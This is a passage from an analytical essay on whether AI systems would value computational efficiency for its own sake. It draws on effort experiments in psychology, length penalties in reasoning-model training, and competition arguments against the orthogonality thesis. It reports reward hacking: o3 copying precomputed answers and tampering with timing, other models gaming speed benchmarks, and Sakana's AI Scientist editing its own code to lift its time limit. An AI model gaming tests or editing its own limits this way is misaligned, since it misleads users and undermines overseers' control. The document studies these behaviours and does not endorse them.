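Yet the cycle burner has good reason to economise. The idealised chip described earlier could use 8,000 joules to do one job at full voltage or four at half voltage. If the cycle burner had limited energy and plenty of time, it would choose half voltage, because it could then waste four times as many cycles. It would also want cheap factories, reliable power and chips with only the parts an empty loop needs.

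The cycle burner would also want to think quickly. Suppose it starts with one processor and needs a plan for getting 1,000 more. A good planning program takes one day and a bad one takes ten. Both use every cycle of the original processor, so planning burns as many cycles as anything else it could do. But if the new processors start work as soon as the plan is ready, after 100 days the machine will have used 99,100 processor-days of cycles with the good program and 90,100 with the bad one.

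Bitcoin miners are in a similar position. Their machines make trillions of guesses a second and throw nearly all of them away, yet the miners compete to buy the chips that make the most guesses per joule.

The cycle burner's goal is coherent because it is defined in terms of cycles, not waste. A goal of wasting computation in the strict sense, by using it for nothing the machine wants, would contradict itself, because any cycle that helped achieve the goal would not be wasted.

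### Efficient at what?

Efficiency is a result divided by the resource used to get it, and the agent's goal determines what counts as each. For the pi calculator, efficiency is digits per cycle, while for the cycle burner it is cycles per joule or per dollar. The same chip could therefore be highly efficient for one machine and useless to the other.

The arguments for an efficiency drive already allow for this. Omohundro expects autonomous systems to make every joule and every atom count "for the creation of expected utility", meaning the system's own utility. *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009) counts a system as exploited if it loses resources with no compensating benefit "according to its own values". By that definition, selling the cycle burner a million chips that do nothing useful does not exploit it.

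"Every intelligent agent is efficient at what it wants" is therefore close to a truism. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* even suggests "efficiency" as a better word for what the orthogonality thesis calls intelligence, which would make the claim almost empty. Combined with some facts about electricity, the claim still implies that both the pi calculator and the cycle burner will want cheap power. But because it applies equally to both machines, it gives no reason to expect any particular final goal.

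Valuing efficiency as an end has to mean caring about a particular resource, such as operations or joules, beyond what that resource does for the agent's other goals. The thrifty machine and the minimiser do this, but the pi calculator doesn't. The cycle burner also cares about operations for their own sake, but it wants to use more of them.

### Telling an end from a means

The earlier test for wanting efficiency as an end offered the pi calculator a saving it had no use for. The test is more reliable if the machine must calculate fewer digits to get the saving. An agent that is indifferent between two methods may pick the more efficient one by chance, but it won't give up digits to do so.

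In practice it is hard to make savings completely useless, so it helps to vary how useful they are. Suppose a kilowatt-hour would yield 2.5 million digits if the machine could use it, and the machine thinks there is a probability p that it can. If it wants only digits, it will give up at most

2,500,000 × p

digits to save the kilowatt-hour. If it also values the saving itself, at 100,000 digits, say, it will give up as many as

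2,500,000 × p + 100,000.

When p is 1, the two limits are 2.5 million and 2.6 million, and a tester could easily mistake the difference for an error in estimating the shadow price. When p is 0.1, they are 250,000 and 350,000. When p is 0, only the machine that values the saving itself will give up anything for it.

Unfortunately, p is the machine's own belief, so the tester can't simply set it. If the tester announces that the electricity is useless, and a machine that wants only digits thinks there is a 4% chance that the tester is wrong, it will give up as many as 100,000 digits to save the electricity, just as if it valued the saving for its own sake. It might also do so because it expected its makers to reward thrift, or because it was following an old rule it hadn't yet revised. Evidence about how the machine reaches its decisions could separate these cases, but its choices alone may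 not.

Bostrom warns that an agent that cooperates with people only because cooperation serves its goal will change its behaviour as soon as it expects to do better by other means. Likewise, an agent that saves resources only because saving serves its goal will have no reason to continue once it doesn't. A machine's owners might see it save electricity for years and then find that it used as much as it could get once electricity was free.

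### Experiments on mental effort

Psychologists have run tests of this kind on people. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, had 43 people choose 500 times between two decks of cards on a screen. Each card showed a coloured number. One colour meant the player had to say whether the number was less than five, and the other whether it was even. In one deck the colour usually stayed the same between cards, while in the other it changed 90% of the time, so the player had to keep switching tasks. The researchers didn't mention this difference. On average, players chose the easier deck 68% of the time, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one.

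Kool and colleagues tried to rule out other reasons for preferring the easy deck. They told players the session would last an hour whatever they chose, so nobody could expect to leave sooner by choosing the easy deck. Fourteen players made mistakes more often on the easy deck than on the hard one but still chose the easy one 80% of the time. Twelve said they hadn't noticed any difference in how often the decks switched, and they chose the easy one 71% of the time. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports a similar preference among 811 people, who chose the easier option 65% of the time.

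In another experiment, avoiding effort slowed the players down. They won each game by either filling or clearing a grid of 88 squares, a few pieces at a time. Switching strategy took mental effort because it reversed which key went with which colour. Sometimes the number of pieces jumped, which made switching the quicker way to win. Players then took the slower route 43% of the time, compared with 34% at the start of a game, when they had no strategy to abandon. Kool and colleagues paid a separate group for each game they finished, and that group's figures were 32% and 30%, with one cent a game working about as well as ten.

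The effect of the payments doesn't show that people value saving mental effort for its own sake, even at less than a cent. An agent that valued the saving only as a means to something else would also give it up if offered enough. The experiments also could not remove every use that the saved effort might have.

In *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (2026), Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau find no consensus about where the cost of mental effort comes from. On one account, hard thinking occupies parts of the mind that could be doing something else, such as daydreaming, and the cost is whatever the person gives up. If so, the card players would be saving effort for a purpose after all. Other accounts trace the cost to the amount of information a person must process, or to the energy needed to put the brain into hard-to-reach states. *The effort hypothesis at the heart of the virtuous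 circle* argues that people have no inherent aversion to effort and instead weigh its costs against its benefits.

People don't seem to dislike computation in general, either. Otto and colleagues note that early visual processing and keeping one's balance don't feel like effort, although both require the brain to process information. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and roughly four fifths of that goes to maintaining its baseline state. People tend to avoid deliberate, controlled thinking, which is a small part of what the brain does. So even if the aversion is a final preference, it isn't a preference for fewer operations or joules, and a person is not a natural example of the thrifty machine.

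### When people want effort

*The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) collects evidence that people and other animals sometimes value effort as well as avoiding it. Some people choose effortful hobbies, such as climbing mountains and doing crosswords. Many species will work for food even when the same food is free. People will pay more for furniture they assembled themselves than for identical furniture that an expert assembled.

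The furniture is not strong evidence that anyone wants effort as an end, because the effort may only have made people like the product more. Inzlicht and colleagues separate these possibilities in a formula. In simplified form, the value of making an effort is

expected value of the results + reward of the effort itself − cost of the effort itself.

The second and third terms apply whether or not the effort succeeds. Someone for whom the second is larger than the third has a reason to make an effort even if it achieves nothing. Inzlicht and colleagues think such people exist, but they acknowledge that there is more evidence that effort adds value to its products than that people value effort itself.

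Choosing effort also doesn't always mean wanting it for its own sake. In *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models*, a quarter of the participants kept making an effort on a number-sorting task even when it earned them no extra money. Asked why, participants said that the task was interesting, that they didn't want to sit doing nothing, or that they wanted to stay in practice. Only the first reason sounds much like wanting the activity for its own sake. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* adds that some people who choose the harder of two tasks lose little speed by doing so, and they may not be seeking effort.

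There is also evidence that effort can begin as a means and become something like an end. Inzlicht and colleagues describe "learned industriousness", in which an animal often rewarded for hard work comes to find the work itself rewarding, or at least less unpleasant. Rats rewarded for pressing a lever hard later persisted longer on an unrelated runway task than rats that had only needed to press it gently. Schoolchildren and college students rewarded for difficult tasks also tried harder at other tasks afterwards.

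### Storing a value instead of working it out

Learned industriousness suggests a more general argument that intelligent agents will come to value efficiency as an end. If a goal is useful in almost every situation, wanting it directly takes less work than figuring out each time why it is useful. Human ancestors ate enough because they liked fatty food, without having to know what a calorie was. Someone who cares about their friends doesn't have to calculate the advantages of each friendship. Saving time and energy is useful so often that it seems like an ideal goal for an agent to want directly.

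Suppose the pi calculator makes many small choices between faster and slower methods. Deriving the value of speed from its final goal takes 1,000 operations per choice, while consulting a built-in preference for speed takes one. The preference is wrong once in every thousand choices, and each mistake wastes 50,000 operations, which adds an average of 50 per choice. Using the preference therefore takes an average of 51 operations per choice, about a twentieth as many as deriving the answer. But if circumstances changed and the preference was wrong one time in ten, using it would take about 5,000 operations per choice, and the machine would do better without it. Similarly, a liking for fat helped people when fat was scarce but can harm them now that it is cheap.

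This is a good argument for storing conclusions, but a weaker one for turning them into final goals. The machine could store the value of speed together with the reason for it, such as a shortage of hardware, and recalculate when the shortage ended. People memorise multiplication tables to save effort, but they don't care about 7 × 8 = 56 for its own sake. (A related reply is that means are almost as easy to pursue as ends.)

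Noticing that a shortage has ended takes computation, and a fixed taste for speed may sometimes require less of it than a stored conclusion that speed is useful under certain conditions. The fixed taste has the clearest advantage when the need for speed never ends. But then the machine would never face a situation where wanting speed as an end and wanting it as a means lead to different choices. A machine with plenty of computing power would also rely less on such shortcuts than an animal does, although some problems would still be too large to work out from first principles.

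### Evolved creatures and designed ones

Humans show that high intelligence is compatible with either disliking or enjoying mental effort. If intelligence required a particular attitude to effort, we would expect the most intelligent people to share it. Among the 811 people mentioned earlier, those with higher IQs avoided demanding tasks somewhat more, but the correlation was only 0.21, so IQ accounts for about 4% of the variation.

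Evolution also relied on tastes for reasons that may not apply to engineers. Genes cannot encode in advance which efforts will succeed, and they influence an animal's choices largely through its likes and dislikes. An engineer can limit a program's computation from outside, for example with a timer, and the program doesn't need to have any preference about it.

The comparison with evolution is closer when engineers train a system instead of writing its goals by hand. If they reward it for short calculations, they select for economical behaviour, as evolution did, without directly choosing the motive behind it.

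## How designers put a price on computation in today's AI systems

Engineers can make an AI system cheaper to run without rewarding it for economy. Most current systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, or parameters, that training adjusts. Their makers can save computation in four places:

- the architecture and hardware, for example by storing each parameter in 3 bits instead of 16
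- the training budget, meaning the time, data and computation that go into adjusting the parameters
- the training score, the number that training is meant to increase
- the settings at use, such as a limit on the length of an answer

Only a change to the training score rewards the system for economical behaviour. The other changes can make it less economical. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compares two versions of a small language model on five tests. With full precision, the model wrote an average of 11,200 tokens per answer, where a token is a word or part of a word. With 3-bit parameters, which take up less memory, it wrote 15,000, about a third more, and its accuracy fell from 48.5% to 37.8%.

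### A price on each token

The simplest way to reward economy is to subtract the cost of computation from the reward for doing the task:

score = task reward − λ × computation.

Here the designers choose the price λ. Unlike a shadow price, it can be higher or lower than the computation is worth to anyone.

Suppose a language model can answer a mathematics question in two ways. A short answer takes 200 tokens and is right 70% of the time, while a long one takes 2,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected scores are:

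| Price per token (λ) | Short answer | Long answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 | long |
| 0.00005 | 0.69 | 0.80 | long |
| 0.0002 | 0.66 | 0.50 | short |

The long answer raises the expected reward by 0.2 but uses 1,800 more tokens, so the two answers score equally when λ is 0.2/1,800, or about 0.00011.

The same price can favour a short answer to one question and a long answer to another. In the table, a price of 0.00005 favours the long answer. It would favour the short answer to an easy question if that answer were right 99% of the time and the long one 99.5%.

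In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers, a program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model doesn't need information about λ or the existence of a score. It might learn to weigh tokens against accuracy, or it might just learn to stop early.

### Adaptive computation time

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a price of this kind to let a network decide how long to compute. After each round of computation, part of the network produces a number between 0 and 1. The network stops when these numbers add up to at least 0.99, and its output is a weighted average of the results from each round. Training minimises

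error + τ × computation,

where τ does the same job as λ. Graves explains that without this term, a network would tend to compute for as long as it could, because that puts off making predictions and so making errors.

In one experiment, networks had to determine whether a list of up to 64 numbers, each 1 or −1, contained an odd or even number of 1s. Networks limited to one round got almost 40% wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. Networks that could take more rounds averaged less than 5% wrong when τ was 0.03 or lower. But the results depended heavily on τ, and Graves had no good way to choose it. He suggested that the choice would be easier if one knew how much money both errors and computation cost. *PonderNet* (2021), which describes a later method, also criticises Graves's method for its sensitivity to τ.

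Graves also describes a version that went wrong. It treated each number as the probability of stopping at that round, and charged for the expected number of rounds. The networks learned to "cheat". Suppose a network's first number is 0.98, the next eight are 0 and the tenth is 1. The formula gives a 98% chance of stopping after one round and a 2% chance of stopping after ten, so it charges for

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18 rounds.

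But the network always runs all ten rounds, because the total doesn't reach 0.99 until the tenth. It can also make that round's values so large that they dominate the average.

It would be odd to say that such a simple network wanted to deceive Graves or to save computation. Training had found parameters that lowered the penalty for computation, and that penalty was a poor measure of how much the network computed.

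### Training without a price on length

Reasoning models are language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, so the number of tokens they write is a rough measure of how much computation they use. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it had trained without penalizing length. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model earned rewards only for correct answers and for using the required format. DeepSeek initially limited each answer to 32,768 tokens and doubled that limit late in training.

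R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the second figure as 71.0%, which DeepSeek originally reported.) Its answers also grew steadily longer as the model checked its work and tried other approaches. Accuracy and length both jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit on answer length.

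This is what one would expect if longer reasoning helped and carried no penalty, as in the first row of the table. But *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traced part of such growth to the formula that turns scores into changes to the model. The method, called GRPO, compares each answer with other answers to the same question. An answer gets a positive "advantage" if its reward is above the group's average and a negative one if it is below. In the version the paper analysed, the formula also divides each answer's contribution by its length.

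Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. The penalty per token is 0.01 for the short answer and 0.001 for the long one, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among right answers, training favours the short ones.

Liu and colleagues removed the division by length and another adjustment that gave extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each version of the formula. In both cases, its answers lengthened as its rewards rose. With the original formula, they kept lengthening even when rewards rose more slowly. The corrected formula curbed this growth and made wrong answers on the tests much shorter, without reducing accuracy. Some of the extra length was therefore a side effect of the formula, though some accompanied better performance. The experiment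 doesn't show how much of the growth in R1-Zero's answers was a side effect, because Liu and colleagues did not retrain that model.

*RL in Name Only* (2025) reports the same bias and finds that training on wrong answers contributes to it. By November 2026, *What Broke & Why* was recommending the correction as a simple fix for training runs in which answers get longer but not more accurate.

Designers can also penalise length by accident. DeepSeek notes that PPO, an older training method, may do this by applying a penalty at each token for departing from an earlier version of the model, so longer answers can build up a larger penalty. But Liu and colleagues found that five popular open-source implementations of PPO also divided by length, which created a bias towards longer answers when the answers were wrong.

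R1-Zero shows that training can make a model much better at reasoning without making it use fewer tokens. DeepSeek says its later model, R1, used fewer tokens on simple problems than on complex ones, but still sometimes reasoned excessively about simple ones. None of this implies that either model enjoyed thinking. Likewise, if a model trained with a length penalty writes short answers, we can't conclude that it dislikes thinking.

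### Penalties and budgets

Other developers did penalise long answers. Also in January 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI described Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model whose training included a reward that favoured shorter answers over longer ones to the same question.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to use whatever number of tokens the user requested. They added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each question and used the score

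1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0, minus 0.0003 × the distance from the requested length.

This rewards the model for using up its budget as well as for staying within it. If the prompt specifies 2,000 tokens and the model gives the right answer in 500, it scores 0.55. It could have scored 1 by writing another 1,500 tokens, even if they added nothing.

Aggarwal and Welleck then trained a second version, L1-Max, to treat the requested length as an upper limit. Wrong answers get no reward, and right ones generally get more the further they are below the limit. L1-Max was as accurate as a comparable model trained without length control, and often used up to half as many tokens as the first version. When asked for short answers, L1-Max averaged 720 tokens and 46.2% accuracy on four mathematics tests, while an ordinary model of the same size averaged 752 tokens and 41.0%. The *HyperCLOVA X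 THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using both kinds of reward to train that model.

A badly chosen price can make a model much worse at its task. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model earned 1 for a right answer and lost 0.005 for each token. After 50 training steps, its average answer to a set of school arithmetic problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, but its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. By the training score, this was an improvement. The average score on these problems before training was

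0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 = 0.147,

and afterwards it was

0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 = 0.209.

Anyone who wanted correct arithmetic would have preferred the original model. The model had no way to signal to its designers that the penalty on computation was too high, and training improved its score on the measure they had specified.

More recent methods are designed to remove only the tokens that contribute little. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each reasoning step helps the model reach the right answer, and penalises the least useful steps most. This cut the length of reasoning by 56.3% on average and improved accuracy by 4.3%. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes another method that penalises tokens more heavily on questions the model usually gets right, leaving it freer to think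 about hard ones. Both methods roughly approximate the value of computation, which depends on whether more thought would improve the decision.

In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a model to begin each response by choosing no reasoning, brief reasoning or extended reasoning. The training score rewarded each choice at a different response length. On school arithmetic problems it had not trained on, the model used 76% fewer tokens, and it was more accurate than other models with answers of similar length.

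These methods can make a model very good at deciding how much to think, but the model may only have learned to recognise easy questions and answer them briefly.

Designers can also reward a model for using more computation. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes a failed attempt to improve reasoning by rewarding longer answers. The answers became much longer, but accuracy hardly changed. In *ATLAS* (2026), a model earned rewards for using special tokens that were supposed to help it reason about images. Without a penalty for overusing them, it wrote as many as 18.7 per response to collect the reward, and its average accuracy on a visual test was 47.0%, compared with 51.3% with the penalty. Removing a separate length penalty made its responses 43.8% longer with no gain in accuracy.

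### Effort settings

Users of the leading models can now choose how much computation to use on a task. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels for Claude Fable 5.2: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The default is high for this model and medium for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same five levels for that model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) linked the effort setting to business customers' growing concern about their AI bills.

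According to Anthropic, the effort setting lets users trade thoroughness against economy "with a single model", and on some models they can change it mid-conversation. It affects the model's reasoning, its replies and its use of tools such as web search. Anthropic describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so even at a low setting, Claude will think about a hard enough problem, but for less time than at a higher one.

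More effort does not always produce a much better result. Anthropic says that most of Fable 5.2's gain in ability comes by the high setting, and that max often adds only a little over xhigh. Anthropic's *Migration guide* warns that Claude Opus 5 can overthink simple tasks at max. At low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check when its instructions are long.

These settings are evidence that the models don't have a strong, fixed desire to save tokens. We would expect a model with that desire to resist using more tokens when a user turned the setting up, but the amount of computation a model uses depends heavily on what the user asks for. The model may have learned a different habit for each setting, or it may use the setting to work out what the user wants. In either case, it could also have a weak preference for saving tokens that the setting usually overrides.

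L1 makes the first possibility easier to understand because Aggarwal and Welleck published the score used to train it. The model learned to write more when the prompt contained a larger number, because the score rewarded this. It could learn to do so without giving any weight to the resources computation requires.

### What a model learns from a price

A model trained with a length penalty might have any of several motives for brevity, or none. It might stop early out of habit. It might be brief to get a high score, or because it wants to help users and thinks that most of them would rather not wait. Or it might value saving tokens for its own sake.

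If these models all gave the same answers during training, they would get the same scores, and training could not select one motive over the others. Designers could later try to distinguish the motives by telling the model that only accuracy counts and checking whether it still gives up accuracy to save tokens. But a model that is brief out of habit might do this too, at least until further training changed the habit.

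The training score is therefore weak evidence about an AI's final goals. It is better evidence about how the AI will behave in situations similar to training, though even there the AI may not behave as the designers intended.

### Programs that only seemed faster

Some models have tried to improve their speed scores without doing the work. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes a case in which OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had to write a fast program. The program o3 wrote copied an answer that the scoring software had already calculated, and interfered with the timing so that it appeared to run almost instantly.

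Models have gamed other tasks too. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes another METR task, in which models had to make a training program run faster while keeping its result nearly the same. METR had found models exploiting the scoring in almost all runs of this task. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that about 30% of solutions gamed the test on GSO, a set of tasks in which models try to speed up software. But such behaviour was much rarer across one large collection of other tasks, where METR found it in only 0.7% of o3's runs.

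Interfering with the timing doesn't make a program faster, so it would have been pointless if o3 had valued fast programs for their own sake. The behaviour is easier to explain if o3 was pursuing a high score and treated speed as one way to get it. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan matched what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time, so it could recognise what the user wanted even though it did something else.

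However, the models may behave this way for reasons other than wanting a high score. METR points out that its tests give the models no reward, so their behaviour there must come from earlier training. In some runs, a model looked for answers to copy when there were none. METR suggests that training may have instilled this behaviour by rewarding similar tricks. That sounds more like a habit than a plan, though a model that wanted a high score might also search for answers it wrongly believed were there.

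The cases also don't show whether o3 valued saving its own computation. Cheating may have taken less thought than writing a fast program, so a model trying to avoid work would also have had a reason to cheat. A better test would make cheating take more tokens than honest work, and vary whether cheating earned a higher score. A model whose only goal was a high score would cheat when that raised its score, while one whose only goal was to save tokens would do the honest work either way.

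The AI Scientist, a 2024 system from the company Sakana AI that used language models to carry out research, had a time limit on its experiments instead of a reward for speed. When an experiment took too long, the system tried to change its own code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. This would have let it use more computation, so the attempt hardly suggests that the system valued efficiency. It may have wanted to finish the experiment, or it may have just produced a fix that programmers commonly use for timeout errors.

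The case also shows how a limit differs from a price. A price on time would have rewarded the system during training for faster experiments, even when they were well within the limit. The time limit only stopped experiments that exceeded it, and it could do that reliably only if the system could not edit it.

### Choosing the shorter task

A more direct way to look for preferences is to give models a choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 language models two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other, and had them carry out the version they chose. Half of the task types were tedious, such as converting temperatures or alphabetizing words, and half were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors. The choices ranged from writing one or two metaphors to doing 80 or 160 temperature conversions.

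When tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reasoned before answering, it correlated at 0.83 with a general index of ability, partly because the more capable ones chose shorter tedious tasks and partly because they chose longer creative ones.

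Wang and colleagues conclude that the models were not simply saving tokens or avoiding length. A model that chose only on the basis of token count would pick the shorter version of both tedious and creative tasks. But the comparison can't rule out a weaker general preference for brevity. If saving tokens made a model 10 percentage points more likely to choose the shorter version of every task, the difference between how often it did so for tedious and creative tasks would stay the same.

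The risk of mistakes, rather than tedium, could also explain these choices. The tedious tasks had right and wrong answers, while the creative ones didn't. Converting 160 temperatures gives a model twice as many chances to make a mistake as converting 80, so a model whose goal was a perfect result would have a reason to choose the shorter list. This reason would be weaker for metaphors. One could test this explanation by offering tedious tasks in which mistakes were impossible, or creative ones with strict rules.

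Wang and colleagues measured effort by the number of tokens, though they acknowledge that effort may involve more than this. They could not compare the models with versions from before the final stages of training, so they could not show where the models' preferences came from. They argue that developers did not deliberately train many of these preferences into the models, since developers reward models for doing tedious work and reasoning models learn to write more tokens. When the researchers let the models do whatever they liked, the more capable ones used more tools and took more turns.

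The study had models choose between doing more and doing less, and the longer version also produced twice as many metaphors or conversions. It therefore did not test whether a model would give up anything for a saving it had no use for.

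## Whether competition favours systems that value intelligence and efficiency

Developers decide what to reward in training, but competition between AIs could favour some goals over others without anyone deciding it should. Some critics of the orthogonality thesis think this would eventually leave only AIs that value intelligence, resources and efficiency for their own sake. Their argument goes roughly like this:

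- Premise 1: Many AIs with different final goals will arise and compete for limited resources.
- Premise 2: An AI whose final goal has nothing to do with its own capability pays a cost that an AI aiming directly at capability avoids.
- Premise 3: Small costs compound until the AIs that pay them are gone or negligible.
- Conclusion: In the long run, the surviving AIs will value intelligence, resources and efficiency as ends.

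The conclusion is a prediction about which AIs will exist, so it is compatible with the weak form of the thesis. The argument threatens the strong form only if merely having a goal makes an AI think less efficiently. A paperclip maximiser uses steel that a rival could put into computers, but so would anyone paid to make paperclips, so that disadvantage comes from the task itself.

### From Land to Lumpenspace

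The philosopher Nick Land made a version of this argument in blog posts in the 2010s. Land thinks that the drives Omohundro described as means, such as efficiency and the acquisition of resources, are the only final goals that matter. He argues that in nature, every final value began as a means and grew out of proportion. In his view, intelligence is the most powerful of these drives because it improves all the other means, so an AI devoted to raising its own intelligence would outcompete one pursuing some outside goal.

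Land also changed the story of Gandhi and the pill. In his version, the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent, but it might alter his values in ways he could not foresee without taking it. Land thinks that anyone who trusts intelligence should take it. A paperclip maximiser might take it too, for a different reason. Suppose it expects to make a million paperclips without the pill, a billion if the pill leaves its goal alone, and none if the pill changes its goal. It should take the pill if the chance of keeping its goal is above one in a thousand. An AI could easily lose its goal in a gamble like this, but nothing in the story suggests that it would probably come to value intelligence instead.

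In *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, Berglas treats existence, rather than intelligence, as the one ultimate goal. In Berglas's example, a programming error makes one of several superintelligent paperclip makers lose its goal of making paperclips. Because it no longer uses resources to make them, it becomes better at surviving than the others and eventually replaces them all.

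A reader of Berglas's post argued that a paperclip maker has to divide its growth between gaining power and making paperclips, while its rival only has to gain power. Another reader answered that this depends on patience. If both AIs can double their factories every year by reinvesting everything, and the paperclip maker is willing to wait 20 years to make paperclips, both will end up with about a million times as many factories as they started with. The power-seeker might even be less patient, and prefer a 25% chance of total power today to a slightly less than 50% chance tomorrow.

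*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 post by the blogger Lumpenspace, builds on Land's position. Lumpenspace expects competition to favour goals that involve gaining intelligence, keeping options open and understanding the world better. But Lumpenspace concedes that an AI could understand human morality perfectly without caring about it, and that the winners might be no kinder to humans than a paperclip maximiser. The post also accepts that simple-minded systems with access to laboratories, hacking tools and money could do enormous damage long before selection removed them.

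Lumpenspace cites humans as weak evidence for the argument. Evolution gave them drives for food, sex and status, yet they also built the Large Hadron Collider, and some have sacrificed the rest of their lives to chess. This suggests that goals can broaden as minds become more capable, but it is less clear that they converge on intelligence. Most people would probably rather be happy than clever, and they use much of what technology gives them for comfort, company and entertainment.

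### Five costs of wanting paperclips

Lumpenspace lists five things a paperclip maximiser would have to do to succeed:

1. learn enough physics, biology, economics and strategy to defeat its rivals
2. keep a coherent idea of what a paperclip is while its picture of the world changes
3. go on wanting paperclips after discovering that it wants them by accident
4. resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive
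5. defend its territory against rivals that aim directly at general capability

Every competitor bears the first burden, since an AI that loved intelligence would also need to learn physics. The fifth is a special disadvantage only if rivals that love intelligence are already stronger, which is what the argument is supposed to show.

The third disadvantage may be negligible. People who learn that their love for their children is a product of evolution don't usually love them less. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser could learn that its goal was an accident of training and not want to change it.

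The second cost is more plausible. An AI that thought in terms of quantum fields might have to keep translating between those terms and the everyday concept of a paperclip. (Lumpenspace draws here on Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis, that values and beliefs do not separate cleanly.) However, "intelligence" and "efficiency" also need translating. An AI that valued efficiency for its own sake would have to decide, for example, whether the electricity used for cooling counts as part of a computation, which is not obviously easier than recognising a paperclip.

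The fourth disadvantage applies to any AI that cares what its successors will want. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025) that systems that don't mind their values drifting could avoid the effort of preventing it. But such a system would not protect any value it placed on efficiency either, so even if competition rewarded indifference to drift, no particular final goal would necessarily last.

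Lumpenspace also describes what would count against the argument. More capable models might keep their literal training targets even as their concepts changed, or AIs able to rewrite themselves might protect their original goals. Reflection might leave narrow goals unchanged, in people as well as in AIs. In complex environments, agents that pursued intelligence might routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets. A single AI might also lock in a narrow goal before selection had time to act.

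The contest between the two kinds of agent is probably the easiest of these to test, because researchers could write the goals into simple simulated agents. With trained models, they would first have to find out what the models' final goals were. One commenter who found the post's argument plausible had trouble making it concrete enough to bet on.

### Capability as a means

The main reply to Premise 2 is that an agent can pursue instrumental goals almost as easily as final ones. In Arbital's example, getting milk from the refrigerator because you want to drink it is not much harder than getting it because you want to get milk from refrigerators. On this view, a capable paperclip maximiser would do science and save computation about as well as an AI that valued these things for their own sake.

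A paperclip maximiser and an AI that only wants to hoard matter both need probes to find the matter, factories to build the probes, and rails to carry titanium to the factories. Laying the rails is the same job for both. Both also have to make sure that their smaller plans don't spoil their larger ones, for example by using up fuel that the probes will need. The paperclip maximiser has to make one extra check, that it will still be able to turn the matter into paperclips. If planning the whole expedition took a trillion operations and the check took a billion, the overhead would be 0.1%.

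Chess programs support the reply. A queen is nearly always worth protecting, but the best programs have no component that protects it unconditionally. They sacrifice it when that leads to a win.

Lumpenspace answers that this shows only that an AI can pursue knowledge and resources without valuing them as ends. Selection also depends on whether the AI's motives survive reflection and changes in its concepts. The distinction is fair, but it makes Premise 2 depend almost entirely on how hard it is to keep a goal stable.

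Another problem for the reply is that some strategies might appeal only to an AI that valued power or speed as an end. Carlsmith discusses what Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that an agent with good values can copy whatever its rivals do to gain resources, and differ only in how it finally uses them. Carlsmith's possible exception is "locusts", AIs that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which a paperclip maximiser would usually consider a waste of material.

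Suppose that burning one galaxy for extra speed would win an AI 1% of the galaxies still unclaimed. If 1,000 were left, the AI would gain ten, so the paperclip maximiser would burn the galaxy too. If 50 were left, the AI would gain half a galaxy, so only the locusts would go ahead. The locusts therefore have an advantage only when the extra speed uses up more resources than it gains, because an AI that wants those resources for something else would then decline.

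Carlsmith thinks the same pressure could operate gradually, favouring agents that increasingly value instrumental goods for their own sake. This is a better argument for Premise 2 than the list of disadvantages, but a poor argument that AIs will value efficiency, because the locusts win by being wasteful. If speed decides the competition, selection could remove AIs that care about getting the most from each joule.

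### Whether 95% is enough

In a discussion on Arbital, Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to quantify the overhead. Yudkowsky was about 99% confident in the thesis, taking it to require that a system be at least 95% as efficient as a rival. Christiano thought 99% was far too confident even if the requirement were only 50%, though he would then call the thesis very likely. He also thought that pursuing human values was much more likely than pursuing paperclips to reduce a system's efficiency, and that a failure of orthogonality would therefore probably be bad news.

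Christiano suggested three possible sources of overhead:

- **Internal competition.** A powerful AI may contain many processes, some of which become good at spreading themselves instead of serving its goal. It may have to keep suppressing them. An AI that simply wanted to expand could let its character change with the competition and spend less on control.
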